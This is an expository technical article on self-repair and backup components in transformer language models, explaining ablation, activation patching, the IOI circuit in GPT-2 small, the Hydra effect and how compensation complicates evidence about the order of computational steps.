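# Self-repair and backup components in language models, and what they do to evidence for the order of computational steps

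## Circuits, ablation and claims about the order of steps

Mechanistic interpretability studies how the parts of a trained neural network compute its outputs. Explanations of language models often describe a sequence of steps, in which some parts of the model compute a result and other parts use it in the next step. Researchers test such an explanation by disabling a part and checking whether the behaviour survives. But models often compensate for the missing part, which is called self-repair. This makes it harder to infer from a damaged model which steps the intact model takes, and in what order.

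### From text to logits

The standard type of language model, the transformer, predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. It first turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, which begins the residual stream at that token's position. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel. Each layer takes its input from the stream and adds its output back in, while the stream itself does no processing. At any depth, the stream is therefore the sum of the starting vector and the outputs of all earlier layers. A layer's output stays in the stream unless a later layer adds something that cancels it.

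The layers alternate between attention and MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers. An attention layer contains several attention heads, which move information from one position in the text to another. Each head compares a query vector at the receiving position with a key vector at each source position to set how much weight, or attention, each source gets. It also computes a value vector at each source, adds these up according to the attention weights, and writes the result into the receiving position's stream. The heads in a layer run in parallel and add their outputs separately, so one can speak of what a single head contributes. An MLP layer is a bank of neurons that transforms what the stream already holds at each position, without moving information between positions. Heads, attention layers, MLP layers and single neurons all count as components.

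At the last position, the model converts the final stream into a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities. Because the stream is a sum, each component's output adds to or subtracts from the logits, apart from a rescaling step just before the end. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, therefore prefer to measure behaviour by the logit difference, which is the logit of the correct token minus the logit of a competing one. Anything that raises both logits equally cancels out. Probabilities are a poorer guide to what a component did, because adding 2 to a logit can raise the token's probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability.

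### Indirect object identification in GPT-2 small

Much of the evidence on self-repair comes from one small task, indirect object identification (IOI), in one small model, GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. Wang, Variengien and colleagues set up the task in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) to see whether they could explain a natural language behaviour from end to end. A typical prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and the right continuation is "Mary". The researchers generated such sentences from 15 templates, filling in names, places and objects at random.

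GPT-2 small does this well. The mean logit difference between the right name and the repeated one is 3.56, which for a single sentence would mean odds of about 35 to 1. The model prefers the right name to the repeated one 99.3% of the time, but the right name gets 49% of the probability on average, with much of the rest going to other words. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) puts the model's accuracy on IOI at roughly 80%. A stricter scoring rule would explain the difference from 99.3%.

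A simple procedure suffices for the task:

1. Find all the names so far (Mary, John, John).
2. Discard the name that occurs twice (John).
3. Output the name that remains (Mary).

Wang and colleagues claim that three classes of attention head implement these steps. Head numbers give the layer and then the head's index within that layer, both counted from zero.

| Class | Main heads | Where it writes | What it does |
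|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate token heads | 0.1, 3.0 | The second "John" | Attend to the first "John" and write its position, which marks the name as a repeat |
| S-inhibition heads | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | The final "to" | Attend to the second "John" and write a signal that lowers the name movers' attention to "John" |
| Name mover heads | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | The final "to" | Attend to "Mary" and copy that name towards the output |

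(The S stands for the subject of the last clause, here John.) The match with the three steps is a little loose, since the duplicate token heads mark a repeat and do not list the names. The full circuit also has more parts, with 26 heads in seven classes. Previous token heads and induction heads supply the same information about the repeated name by a second route, negative name movers push the output away from the right answer, and backup name movers copy the name when the regular name movers are disabled.

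Together these heads form a circuit. Researchers represent the model as a graph whose nodes are components and whose edges are direct influences of earlier components on later ones. A circuit is a part of this graph that is responsible for some behaviour. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) gives the usual test, which is that a circuit is a faithful explanation if the behaviour survives when the experimenter disables every node and edge outside it. The IOI circuit does fairly well on this test. With all other heads disabled, it keeps 87% of the full model's logit difference, about 3.10 out of 3.56.

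The example is old for this field but still in use. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit for finding circuits, describes IOI as the most-replicated task in the circuit-discovery literature. *Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) tests its method on GPT-2 small and IOI, as well as on much larger models.

### Ablation

Ablating, or disabling, a component means replacing its output with something that lacks the information under study. The choice of replacement matters, as with name mover head 9.9 on the Mary and John prompt.

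Zero ablation replaces the head's output with a vector of zeros, so the head adds nothing to the stream. This is simple, but zero is an arbitrary value. Later components may rely on the head's average output as a constant, and removing it can do damage unrelated to names. Wang and colleagues found the results noisy.

Mean ablation replaces a head's output with its average over a set of reference prompts. Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences from the same template with three unrelated names, such as "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Charlie gave a drink to". This average can still carry the information that a name belongs in this place, but not which name. If they had averaged over ordinary IOI sentences instead, the replacement would have kept everything those sentences share, including the fact that one of the names occurs twice.

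Resample ablation replaces the head's output with its output on one other prompt, such as the Alice and Bob sentence. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) prefer this variant in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, citing the argument that zeros and averages both push the model too far from any state it reaches on real text.

### Activation patching, noising and denoising

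Resample ablation is a special case of activation patching, in which the experimenter runs a model on one prompt while setting some component to the value it takes on another. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate activation patching with factual recall. The experimenter runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves the output of every MLP layer. The experimenter then runs it on "The Colosseum is in", overwrites one MLP layer's output with the saved one, and measures how far the logits move from "Rome" towards "Paris". This second run is repeated for each MLP layer.

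A patching result always reflects the difference between two prompts. Here, the layers that shift the answer are those that carry information about the landmark. Layers that register only that the sentence is in English, or that it states where something is, do not show up because the two prompts agree on those points. If the source were an Italian sentence about the Colosseum, the same procedure would identify the layers that represent the language, not those that represent the landmark.

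Experimenters can run the procedure in two directions, called noising and denoising. Both use the Mary and John prompt as the clean prompt, and a corrupted version in which Mary does the giving ("When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to"), so that the right answer becomes "John". In noising, the experimenter runs the model on the clean prompt and substitutes values from the corrupted one. If giving the S-inhibition heads their corrupted outputs shrinks Mary's lead over John, the clean outputs were necessary to maintain the behaviour. In denoising, the experimenter runs the model on the corrupted prompt and substitutes values from the clean one. If the clean outputs of the S-inhibition heads bring back Mary's lead, they were sufficient to restore the behaviour.

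Vaidyanathan and colleagues write the two quantities as follows. Let *a* be the clean prompt and *a′* the corrupted one, let M be the set of patched components, and let Y(*p*, M(*q*)) be the logit difference on prompt *p* when M takes the values it has on prompt *q*. Then:

- Noising effect = Y(*a*, M(*a*)) − Y(*a*, M(*a′*))
- Denoising effect = Y(*a′*, M(*a*)) − Y(*a′*, M(*a′*))

Noising and denoising can find different parts of the same circuit. Heimersheim and Nanda show why with an invented circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the two words together and raises the logit of "Prize". The corrupted prompt consists of random words. Noising the head, the neuron or either word's embedding breaks the completion, so noising finds every part of the circuit. Denoising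 finds only the neuron. Restoring the head's clean output doesn't restore the answer, because the embedding of "Peace" is still corrupted. Restoring the neuron does, because its clean value already reflects clean versions of everything before it. Successful denoising therefore identifies a point through which all the needed information passes, but any number of steps may come before that point.

### What a sequential circuit explanation claims

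The account of IOI in terms of duplicate token, S-inhibition and name mover heads is a sequential circuit explanation, in which named components carry out named steps in order, each using what the previous one wrote. Such an explanation involves three claims, and evidence for one does not necessarily support the others.

A claim about the order of steps implies that each step happens. On the Mary and John prompt, something in the model detects the repetition of "John", something lowers the attention that "John" receives, and something copies "Mary". Researchers often check this with a probe, a small classifier trained to read a given piece of information from a layer's activations. But as Sawant and Krejčí (2026) note in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, finding information in a layer does not explain how the model uses it to produce an output.

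A claim about the order of steps is also a claim that the later step uses the earlier step's output. For IOI, there is indirect evidence of this. Wang and colleagues found that the S-inhibition heads output the position of the first "John", although they attend mainly to the second. They must therefore get that position from another head's output. The duplicate token heads are a plausible source, because they attend from the second "John" to the first.

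The claim is also that this route produces the behaviour in the unmodified run, so most of Mary's lead of 3.56 on ordinary prompts has to come through this chain of heads. It is not enough that the model contains such a chain, or that the chain works when everything else is switched off.

In a single forward pass, information moves only from earlier layers to later ones. Name mover head 9.9 can read what S-inhibition head 8.6 wrote, but not the reverse, and heads 9.6 and 9.9 can't read each other's output because they are in the same layer. Layer numbers can therefore refute a proposed order of steps, but they can't establish one, because every component has access to the output of all earlier layers and may use almost none of it.

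How much goes unused? By the count of Conmy and colleagues, GPT-2 small has about 32,000 edges. For the task of completing "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year, their search algorithm kept 68. The number depends on a threshold that the user sets, though no plausible setting would bring it anywhere near the total. Elhage and colleagues reported something similar in a two-layer model without MLP layers, where most heads took no substantial part in any chain of one head reading another. (They later attached a correction to the diagram behind this observation, which a software bug had distorted.)

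Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, ran Llama 3.1 70B on ten mathematical word problems, skipped one layer at a time, and measured how much each later layer's contribution changed relative to its normal size. Skipping a layer in the first half of the model changed later layers' contributions far more than skipping one in the second half, even though the second-half layers mattered just as much for the prediction. This suggests that the second-half layers mostly do not build on one another, although they run in sequence.

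### The argument from ablation

Layer order alone does not show that a model uses a step. The simplest argument that it does is that ablating (removing) the step makes the behaviour fail. Researchers often use this argument. For example, *Causal Evidence of Stack Representations in Modeling Counter Languages Using Transformers* (2026) studies models that predict strings of symbols in artificial languages. It reports that accuracy on whole sequences fell to nearly zero after the removal of a single direction in a model's activations that represents a stack (a store in which the last item in is the first out). It concludes that the representation is causally necessary for the model's performance.

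To argue for a sequence, researchers apply the same argument to each step and infer the order from the layer numbers. Wang and colleagues report figures that fit this pattern, from runs in which they had already mean-ablated every head outside the IOI circuit. The circuit alone has a logit difference of about 3.10. Removing the duplicate token heads lowers it to 0.60, so the model needs to detect the repeated name. It falls to 0.24 without the four S-inhibition heads, so the model also needs to suppress attention to that name. The duplicate token heads are in layers 0 and 3, and the S-inhibition heads are in layers 7 and 8. On this argument, GPT-2 small first detects the repetition and then uses the result to steer the name movers towards "Mary".

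## Self-repair: definition, measurement and size

Ablating a component changes the residual stream that later components read, so their outputs usually change too, often in a way that restores part of what was lost. Arguments from ablation use the drop in the output to measure what the missing component did, which works only if the rest of the model behaves as before. To measure how much is restored, an experimenter has to separate the component's direct contribution to the output from its effect on what other components contribute.

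### Total, direct and indirect effects

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, borrow three definitions from the study of causal inference. Suppose a component's output is *c* in the intact run and the experimenter replaces it with *c′*. Let *r* stand for the outputs of all the other components in the intact run, and *r′* for their outputs after they have responded to the replacement. Y(*c*, *r*) is the quantity of interest, such as the logit of the correct token. Then:

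- Total effect = Y(*c′*, *r′*) − Y(*c*, *r*)
- Direct effect = Y(*c′*, *r*) − Y(*c*, *r*)
- Indirect effect = Y(*c*, *r′*) − Y(*c*, *r*)

An ordinary ablation measures a component's total effect, because everything downstream can change in response. To measure the direct effect, the experimenter replaces the component's output and holds all the others at their original values. To measure the indirect effect, the experimenter restores the component's original output and holds the others at the values they took after the ablation.

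The IOI circuit has examples of both direct and indirect effects. Name mover head 9.9 writes at the final position, where the model makes its prediction, so it has a large direct effect on Mary's logit. Duplicate token head 0.1 writes at the second "John", and its signal reaches the final position only through later attention heads, so its effect on the answer is entirely indirect. A component that carries out an early step is expected to have no direct effect, so a direct effect of zero is not evidence that a component is idle.

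### Reading the direct effect from a component's output

Because the residual stream is a sum, researchers can measure direct effects without the laborious work of holding thousands of components fixed.

At the end, the model divides the final stream *z* by its overall size σ (the root mean square of its entries), then multiplies the result by a matrix W to get one logit per token. This multiplication is called unembedding. W here includes some learned scaling factors. The logit of the correct token is *z* · *w* / σ, where *w* is the column of W for that token.

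The division by σ is the only obstacle to splitting this logit among the components, since σ depends on all of them at once. If the experimenter fixes σ at its value in the intact run, the logit becomes a plain sum, with one term *c* · *w* / σ for each component. Call this term u(*c*). Replacing *c* with *c′* while everything else stays the same changes the logit by

u(*c′*) − u(*c*)

which is the direct effect. In zero ablation u(*c′*) is zero, so the direct effect is −u(*c*). In resample ablation u(*c′*) is usually close to zero, because a head's output on an unrelated prompt rarely favours the same token. So a single intact run is enough to estimate the direct effect of every component, by unembedding each output separately.

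The sign can cause confusion because researchers often use "direct effect" for the contribution u(*c*) itself. A head "with a direct effect of 0.5" adds 0.5 to the correct logit, so removing it changes the logit by −0.5 if nothing else responds.

McGrath and colleagues also centre the logits by subtracting their average over the vocabulary, so that a shift common to all tokens doesn't count as an effect.

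### The self-repair formula

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, define self-repair as the difference between the change in the logit and the change in the component's direct effect:

self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE

Suppose an attention head has a direct effect of 0.5 on the correct token's logit, and ablating the head reduces that effect to about zero, so ΔDE is −0.5. If the logit falls by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3, meaning the rest of the model has made up for three fifths of the loss.

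In terms of the earlier definitions, this is the total effect minus the direct effect. Because the logit is a sum, the difference is the indirect effect plus a small amount from the change in σ. Self-repair is therefore an indirect effect that opposes the direct one, rather than an extra process on top of the three effects.

The same head could have produced other results:

| Change in the logit | Self-repair | What happened |
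|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0 | No net response |
| −0.2 | 0.3 | Partial repair |
| 0 | 0.5 | Full repair |
| +0.1 | 0.6 | Overshoot: the model does better without the head |
| −0.8 | −0.3 | Downstream breakage |

The naive picture of a circuit predicts downstream breakage. Later components need the head's output, so they do worse without it, and the total damage exceeds the direct effect. Rushing and Nanda exclude such cases from self-repair when the head's direct effect was positive. If the head was lowering the correct logit, the signs flip and repair itself comes out negative. The formula also gives only a net figure, so a result of zero could mean that nothing responded or that repair in one place cancelled breakage in another.

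A model can keep giving the right answer after an ablation without any self-repair. Suppose two name mover heads each add 2 to the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John", and nothing else affects this difference. Removing one head lowers the difference from 4 to 2. This drop equals the head's direct effect, so self-repair is zero. The model still answers "Mary" because the other head contributes the same 2 as before. An experimenter can distinguish this redundancy from self-repair by comparing the change in the logit difference with the direct effect, but not by checking only whether the answer is right.

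The formula is less useful for measuring redundancy earlier in a chain. Suppose two early heads both detect the repeated name and a later head needs only one of them. Removing either early head leaves the answer unchanged, so Δlogit is zero. Neither head affects the answer directly, so ΔDE is also zero, and so is the measured self-repair. Rushing and Nanda acknowledge that their method covers only the repair of direct effects. The method is most informative about the last steps of a circuit, and the published figures for self-repair are mostly about those steps.

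### Removing whole layers from Chinchilla 7B

McGrath and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied a 32-layer model with 7 billion parameters from the Chinchilla family. It was trained without dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. Wang and colleagues had suggested that dropout caused the backup heads in GPT-2 small. A network that often loses parts during training might learn to manage without them.

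The prompts were factual statements from the Counterfact collection, cut off before the final fact. For example, the model should continue "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of" with "baseball". For each of 1,209 prompts, the researchers ablated each attention and MLP layer in turn at the final position. They used resample ablation with outputs from 15 other prompts and averaged the results, because single replacements gave noisy results. They tracked the logit of the token that the intact model ranked first.

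They first compared two measures of each layer's importance, its direct effect (measured by unembedding) and its total effect (measured by ablation). For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. It should have been at least as large, because ablating a layer removes its own contribution and may also damage later layers that depend on it. The two measures were also poorly correlated except in the late layers.

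To see where the difference came from, they unembedded every layer's output again after each ablation. In one example, they ablated attention layer 18, and attention layer 20 then contributed substantially more to the answer than it had in the intact model. Other attention layers hardly changed. The researchers named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads when one is cut off, though they concede that the match is imperfect because the replacement doesn't fully make up for the loss. Several later MLP layers, which had been lowering the logit of the top token, also lowered it less after the ablation.

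#### Two ways to get a total effect of zero

The paper uses a toy model to separate these two responses. There is an input *u*, a component whose output *x* equals *u*, and a final output

y = x + f(x, u)

where f is everything downstream that can respond. The experimenter ablates the component by setting *x* to 0. Which functions f would leave y unchanged? McGrath and colleagues give two:

- Erasure: f(x, u) = −x
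- Self-repair: f(x, u) = 0 if x = u, and u otherwise

With *u* = 2, the values are:

| | x | f | y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erasure, intact | 2 | −2 | 0 |
| Erasure, ablated | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Self-repair, intact | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Self-repair, ablated | 0 | 2 | 2 |

In the erasure model, the downstream part always cancels whatever the component writes, so the component never affects the output. In the self-repair model, the component produces the entire output in the intact run, and a replacement produces it after the ablation. Ablating the component has a total effect of zero in both models, so this result can't distinguish a component with no net influence from one that produces the entire output in the intact run.

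The self-repair formula doesn't separate them either. It gives 2 for both models, because in each one *x* falls by 2 and *f* rises by 2. McGrath and colleagues use "self-repair" only for the second model, while Rushing and Nanda use it for both. The value of *f* before the ablation does distinguish them, since it is −2 for erasure and 0 for replacement. This value is more informative than the change in downstream components, so a study should not report the change alone.

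#### How much came back

For the full data set, McGrath and colleagues added up all the downstream changes into a compensatory effect. After an ablation of attention layer *m*, in a model with L layers, it is

CE = Σ ΔDE(attention layer *l*), for *l* from *m* + 1 to L, plus Σ ΔDE(MLP layer *l*), for *l* from *m* to L

where each ΔDE is a layer's direct effect in the ablated run minus its direct effect in the intact run. The second sum starts at *m* because the MLP in each layer comes after the attention. Apart from the contribution of σ, which this sum leaves out, the compensatory effect is the same quantity as Rushing and Nanda's self-repair.

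The compensatory effect correlated closely with the direct effect only in the intermediate layers. Early layers have large total effects but almost no direct effect, so there is little direct effect to compensate for. The last layers have few later layers that could compensate for them. The correlation was strongest at attention layer 23, where a linear fit across the 1,209 prompts explained 92% of the variance.

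That figure means that the size of a layer's direct effect strongly predicted the size of the response, not that the model restored 92% of the loss. The variance explained would be 100% if downstream layers always restored exactly a tenth of what an ablation removed. The amount restored depends on the slope of the line, which was below one at every layer after layer 13. At the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, the model restored about 70% of the lost logit, so a layer that adds 1 to the correct logit would appear in an ablation to add about 0.3.

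The paper attributes the 92% to the Hydra effect, but its breakdown by layer type suggests that this compensation, the most regular in the study, is mostly MLP layers erasing less, with little sign of another attention layer taking over. Other attention layers account for more of the response when the ablated layer is early. By layer 22 the MLP response is the better predictor, and at layer 23 nearly all of the response comes from MLP layers that erase less than they did before the ablation.

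Dropout isn't necessary for self-repair, since the model in this study was trained without it and still shows the effect. The study's numbers are harder to generalise, because they describe one model on one kind of prompt and removing a whole attention layer is a drastic intervention.

### Removing single heads on ordinary text

Rushing and Nanda tested whether the effect also occurs with a gentler intervention and more varied text. They used models from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama families and text from The Pile, a large mixed collection on which the Pythia models had been trained. They ran 1 million tokens through the Pythia models and the two smaller GPT-2 models, and fewer through the others. They ablated one attention head at a time, replacing its outputs with outputs from unrelated passages of the same kind of text, and measured the logit of the token that actually came next.

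Most heads have a sizeable direct effect on only a small share of tokens, so an average over all the text would mostly reflect tokens on which the head matters little. For the comparison across models, the researchers therefore kept only the 2% of tokens on which each head had its largest direct effect. The results describe what happens when a head is removed where it contributes most to the answer, which is also where its removal is of most interest in an ablation study.

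Many heads in the later layers of every model tested showed self-repair on these tokens. Even heads in the last layer of Pythia-1B did, although no attention or MLP layer follows them and only the final normalisation could have caused the repair. Repair was incomplete on average, so removing a head still did noticeable damage, but less than its direct effect would suggest.

The amount of self-repair varies widely between tokens. Rushing and Nanda plotted 5,000 individual tokens for each of four heads in Pythia-410M. Two of the heads looked partly repaired on average, but the amount ranged from very little to more than the entire direct effect, in which case the model predicted the right token better without the head. A third, head 14 in layer 20, often had a substantial direct effect, but the change in the logit after its removal was not clearly related to the size of that effect. The researchers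 suggest that other components repair this head almost completely. They conclude that simple rules, such as 70% repair for every late head, are plainly false.

Self-repair is also hard to reduce to one percentage because the calculation divides by the direct effect, which is close to zero on most tokens. If a head adds 0.01 to a logit and removing it happens to shift later components by 0.1, the calculated self-repair is 1,000%. A handful of such tokens can dominate an average. Rushing and Nanda tried to limit the problem by keeping only the tokens with large direct effects and clipping each percentage to between 0 and 100. But clipping records every overshoot as full repair and every case of breakage as no repair, so the resulting percentages partly reflect the clipping. The 70% from Chinchilla avoids this problem because it comes from a slope fitted across prompts, but a slope doesn't show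 how much individual prompts vary.

Some kinds of head may not be repaired at all. Rushing and Nanda mention that previous token heads and induction heads, which handle early steps in IOI, didn't seem to be repaired. They call this anecdotal, and their measure is also poorly suited to early steps.

### Model size

These two studies used older models. GPT-2 dates from 2019, the Chinchilla design from 2022, and Pythia and the first Llama from 2023. All are also much smaller than the leading models of 2026, which matters because there is now evidence that the strength of self-repair varies with model size.

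Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, measured self-repair on IOI in six Pythia models with between 410 million and 12 billion parameters. These models suit the question well because they were all trained on the same data in the same order. In each model, the researchers identified retrieval heads, which play much the same role as the name movers in GPT-2 small, and zeroed enough of them to remove a direct contribution of roughly 0.8 from the logit difference. Matching this amount across models was necessary because the ten strongest heads contribute different amounts in different models.

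On 2,000 new prompts, the results were as follows. The last column is calculated from the other two.

| Pythia model | Direct contribution removed | Change in logit difference | Share repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 0.80 | +0.07 | 108% |
| 1B | 0.80 | +0.23 | 128% |
| 1.4B | 0.76 | +0.03 | 104% |
| 2.8B | 0.89 | −0.48 | 46% |
| 6.9B | 0.83 | −0.56 | 32% |
| 12B | 0.85 | −0.58 | 32% |

The three smallest models overcompensated, favouring the right name slightly more after losing heads that had promoted it. An experimenter who relied on ablation would conclude that these heads do nothing, or even that they work against the right name. In the largest models, about two thirds of the damage reached the output. Self-repair dropped mostly between 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters, rather than declining steadily with size. The researchers also tried a milder form of damage, rounding the retrieval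 heads' weights to 4-bit numbers instead of removing the heads. The share of the loss that reached the output rose unevenly from 55% in the smallest model to 91% in the largest.

Net repair can understate how much components in the larger models respond. The 32% for the 12B model is what remains after sizeable repair and sizeable breakage partly cancel. When the researchers held the model's main backup heads at their original outputs, the damage grew from 0.58 to 0.88. When they also held the heads that normally suppress the right name, it reached 1.02. This was more than the 0.85 they had originally removed, so the responses of the rest of the model were, on balance, adding to the damage.

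The evidence for this trend comes from one task with templated sentences, and it relies on zero ablation, the variant most likely to push a model into an unnatural state. It is unknown whether the trend continues beyond 12 billion parameters. If it does, ablation results would be less misleading in large models than the work on GPT-2 small suggests, at least for the final steps of a task like this one.

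### Newer models and another readout

In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) tested how four somewhat newer models judge whether a statement is true or false. The models had between 7 and 9 billion parameters and came from the Llama 3, Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral families. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for just over half of the total effect on the verdict. The researchers gradually weakened the signal in these neurons and measured how the contributions of other parts changed. Most of the parts they tested shifted towards supporting the verdict, which they explain by an opposing counterweight that was already present in the intact model. They report a rate of response for each part rather than the share of the lost output that was restored, so their results confirm compensation in these models but can't be compared with the 70% from Chinchilla.

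They also object to the earlier studies' use of unembedding to measure contributions. Unembedding a component's output is a less reliable guide to its role the further the component is from the end of the model, because much of that output is meant for other components. They think this is why researchers have found compensating components only in late layers. They instead replace a part's value in the already damaged model with the value it takes on a matching statement of the opposite truth value, then recompute everything after it. The objection applies more to claims about which components compensate than to measurements of the overall amount. The self-repair formula needs only the final logit and the direct effect of the ablated component, and it holds whichever later components made up the difference. But if an early component's output changes first and a late component passes that change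 on, all the compensation will appear under unembedding to come from the late one.

### Adjacent layers that write against each other

Separate research has found opposition between layers in models without ablations. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared the vectors that different layers add to the residual stream, over about 100,000 tokens of Wikipedia text. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors in the same direction, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. In five of seven model families (Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2), the average for neighbouring layers was about −0.2. If both vectors are equally long, each layer cancels about a fifth of what the previous layer added. Layers further apart did not oppose each other on average.

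This reduces a layer's effect, but it isn't self-repair as Rushing and Nanda define it, since there is no ablation and no lost logit to restore. The two also don't always occur together, since Patrawala and colleagues found no such opposition in GPT-2, where self-repair is well documented.

One of their experiments comes close to an ablation. They varied how much of a layer's output the next layer received, from none to twice the normal amount, and the opposition grew and shrank roughly in proportion. When they removed the output entirely, the next layer sometimes began to write in the same direction as the missing vector, mainly in the earlier part of the model. This resembles the Hydra effect, but measured by directions in the residual stream rather than by the answer's logit. The researchers caution that such extreme settings put a model in states it never reaches in normal use.

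They interpret the opposition as a process in which one layer adds candidate features and the next removes those that don't fit the context, though they say they did not test this. In *Closed Gates Leak*, Dam and Gopalakrishnan (2026) removed one layer's output from the input of the next layer's MLP to see how much of the opposition was a response to that output. In all ten models they tested with gated MLPs, now a common type, the next MLP dampened the preceding layer's output no more than it dampened that layer's output from another token. The opposition therefore looks more like a general shrinking of whatever is in the MLP's input than a correction of the preceding layer's mistakes.

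It is not universal among newer models either. Dam and Gopalakrishnan also measured gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI released in 2025, and found that its neighbouring layers reinforced each other, with an average similarity of about +0.19.

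## Backup name-mover heads in GPT-2 small

Researchers first noticed self-repair in the indirect object identification (IOI) circuit, which is still the best-documented case. Removing name mover heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 leaves most of the model's preference for "Mary" intact, although it should destroy that preference if those heads carry out the last step of the task.

### Removing the name movers

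Wang and colleagues came across compensation unexpectedly, while checking whether they had missed any name movers. They checked because each class of head in their circuit had several members with much the same function. They had found the first three name movers by path patching, which changes one head's output along chosen routes and keeps the original values on the others. Here the routes ran from each head to the logits without passing through other attention heads. When they mean-ablated all three name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%.

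When the researchers repeated the path patching in the damaged model, heads that had contributed only slightly before were now the main contributors. They kept eight and called them backup name mover heads. They admit that the selection was arbitrary. They chose heads whose effect on the logit difference exceeded 2% and that didn't already belong to another class. The exact choice made little difference to how the circuit behaved.

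The eight heads are a mixed group. Before the removal, Wang and colleagues observed four kinds of behaviour:

- Heads 9.0, 10.1, 10.6 and 10.10 closely resemble the name movers. They attend to "Mary" and copy that name.
- Heads 10.2 and 11.9 attend equally to "Mary" and the first "John", and copy both names.
- Head 11.2 attends more to the first "John" and mainly copies that name.
- Head 9.7 attends to the second "John" and writes against Mary's lead. It seems to track the subjects of clauses and copy them.

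Only half of the group looked like weaker name movers in the intact model, and two heads favoured the wrong name. The researchers did not investigate these differences in depth.

At least two of the eight heads count as backups even though their own output doesn't change. Heads 9.0 and 9.7 are in the same layer as 9.6 and 9.9, and one layer before 10.0, so they can't read the output of any of the three removed heads. What they write at the final position must be the same before and after the removal. Their measured influence on the logits can still change, because the path patching included routes through later MLP layers, which do respond to the removal.

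### The negative name movers

Path patching in the intact model had also revealed two heads, 10.7 and 11.10, that lower Mary's lead. These negative name movers attend to names as the name movers do but write in the opposite direction.

Wang and colleagues tested this with a copy score. They calculated what a head would write if it attended perfectly to a given name, and counted how often that name was among the five tokens whose logits rose most. The three name movers scored above 95%, while an average head scored less than 20%. When they reversed the sign of the output, the negative name movers scored 98% and an average head scored 12%. The researchers speculate that the negative name movers make the model's predictions less confident, which would reduce the training penalty for confident errors.

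This opposition is strong. In *Mechanistic Tomography*, Erramilli (2026) mean-ablated both negative heads in eight prompt conditions (four sentence frames, each with the names in two orders), and the correct name's lead rose by 2.27 on average.

After Wang and colleagues removed the name movers, both negative heads pushed less strongly against the right name, and head 10.7 began to push toward it. Erramilli's totals imply a similar change, since removing the negative heads after the name movers raises the lead by only about 0.44. Erramilli attributes this to copy suppression, in which these heads push against names that earlier heads have begun to copy. Without the name movers, they have less to suppress. The loss of this suppression is one way erasure can end, and it would restore part of Mary's lead even if no other head took over the copying.

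*Copy Suppression* (2023) concludes from an analysis of the model's weights that the name movers' output also keeps backup heads from attending to the right name, so removing that output increases their attention to the name.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

The backup heads also showed that the usual test of a circuit was too weak, so Wang and colleagues proposed three criteria. Let M be the whole model, C the circuit, and F(X) the average logit difference when only the parts in X are active and everything else is mean-ablated.

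Faithfulness requires the circuit to perform about as well as the model, so that

|F(M) − F(C)|

is small. The 26-head circuit, which keeps 87% of the model's logit difference, has a gap of 0.46.

The researchers compared this circuit with a simpler one of 13 heads, which has the name movers and the main heads for the earlier steps but no backup or negative name movers. Its gap from the full model was only 0.1. The simpler circuit is at least as good an explanation by faithfulness alone, but it leaves out the heads that keep the behaviour going when the name movers are removed.

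Their toy example shows what went wrong. A model contains two identical chains of components, either of which is enough to produce the answer. A circuit that contains only the first chain is perfectly faithful, yet it omits half of the mechanism. Removing the first chain from both the circuit and the model reveals the omission, because the circuit then has nothing left while the model still answers through the second chain.

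Completeness turns this into a general test. For every set K of components in the circuit,

|F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)|

should be small, where ∖K means "with K removed as well". Wang and colleagues call this quantity the incompleteness score. If K is the three name movers, the model keeps 95% of its logit difference, about 3.4. The simpler circuit has no name mover of any kind left and does far worse. The larger circuit contains the backup heads, so it holds up much as the model does.

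A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, too many to test. The researchers chose sets at random, by removing whole classes of heads, and by a greedy search that added one component at a time to maximize the incompleteness score. The 26-head circuit had low incompleteness scores on the random and whole-class sets, unlike the simpler circuit.

Both circuits failed badly under the greedy search. Scores for the 26-head circuit reached 3.09, which is 87% of the model's original logit difference. (The match with the faithfulness figure is a coincidence.) The runs being compared differ only in the parts outside the circuit, so those parts must be able to change the logit difference by 3.09 when a particular combination of circuit heads is missing. Most of the sets the search found contained heads from several classes and had no obvious interpretation, so it remains unclear what the circuit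 leaves out.

Minimality guards against the opposite mistake. The entire model would pass the completeness test trivially, so each component *v* has to justify its inclusion. There must be some set K for which

|F(C∖(K ∪ {*v*})) − F(C∖K)|

is large, meaning that removing *v* matters once K is already gone. For most heads, K was the rest of the head's own class. Every head in the circuit changed the result by at least 1% of the original logit difference, with the backup heads among the least important individually.

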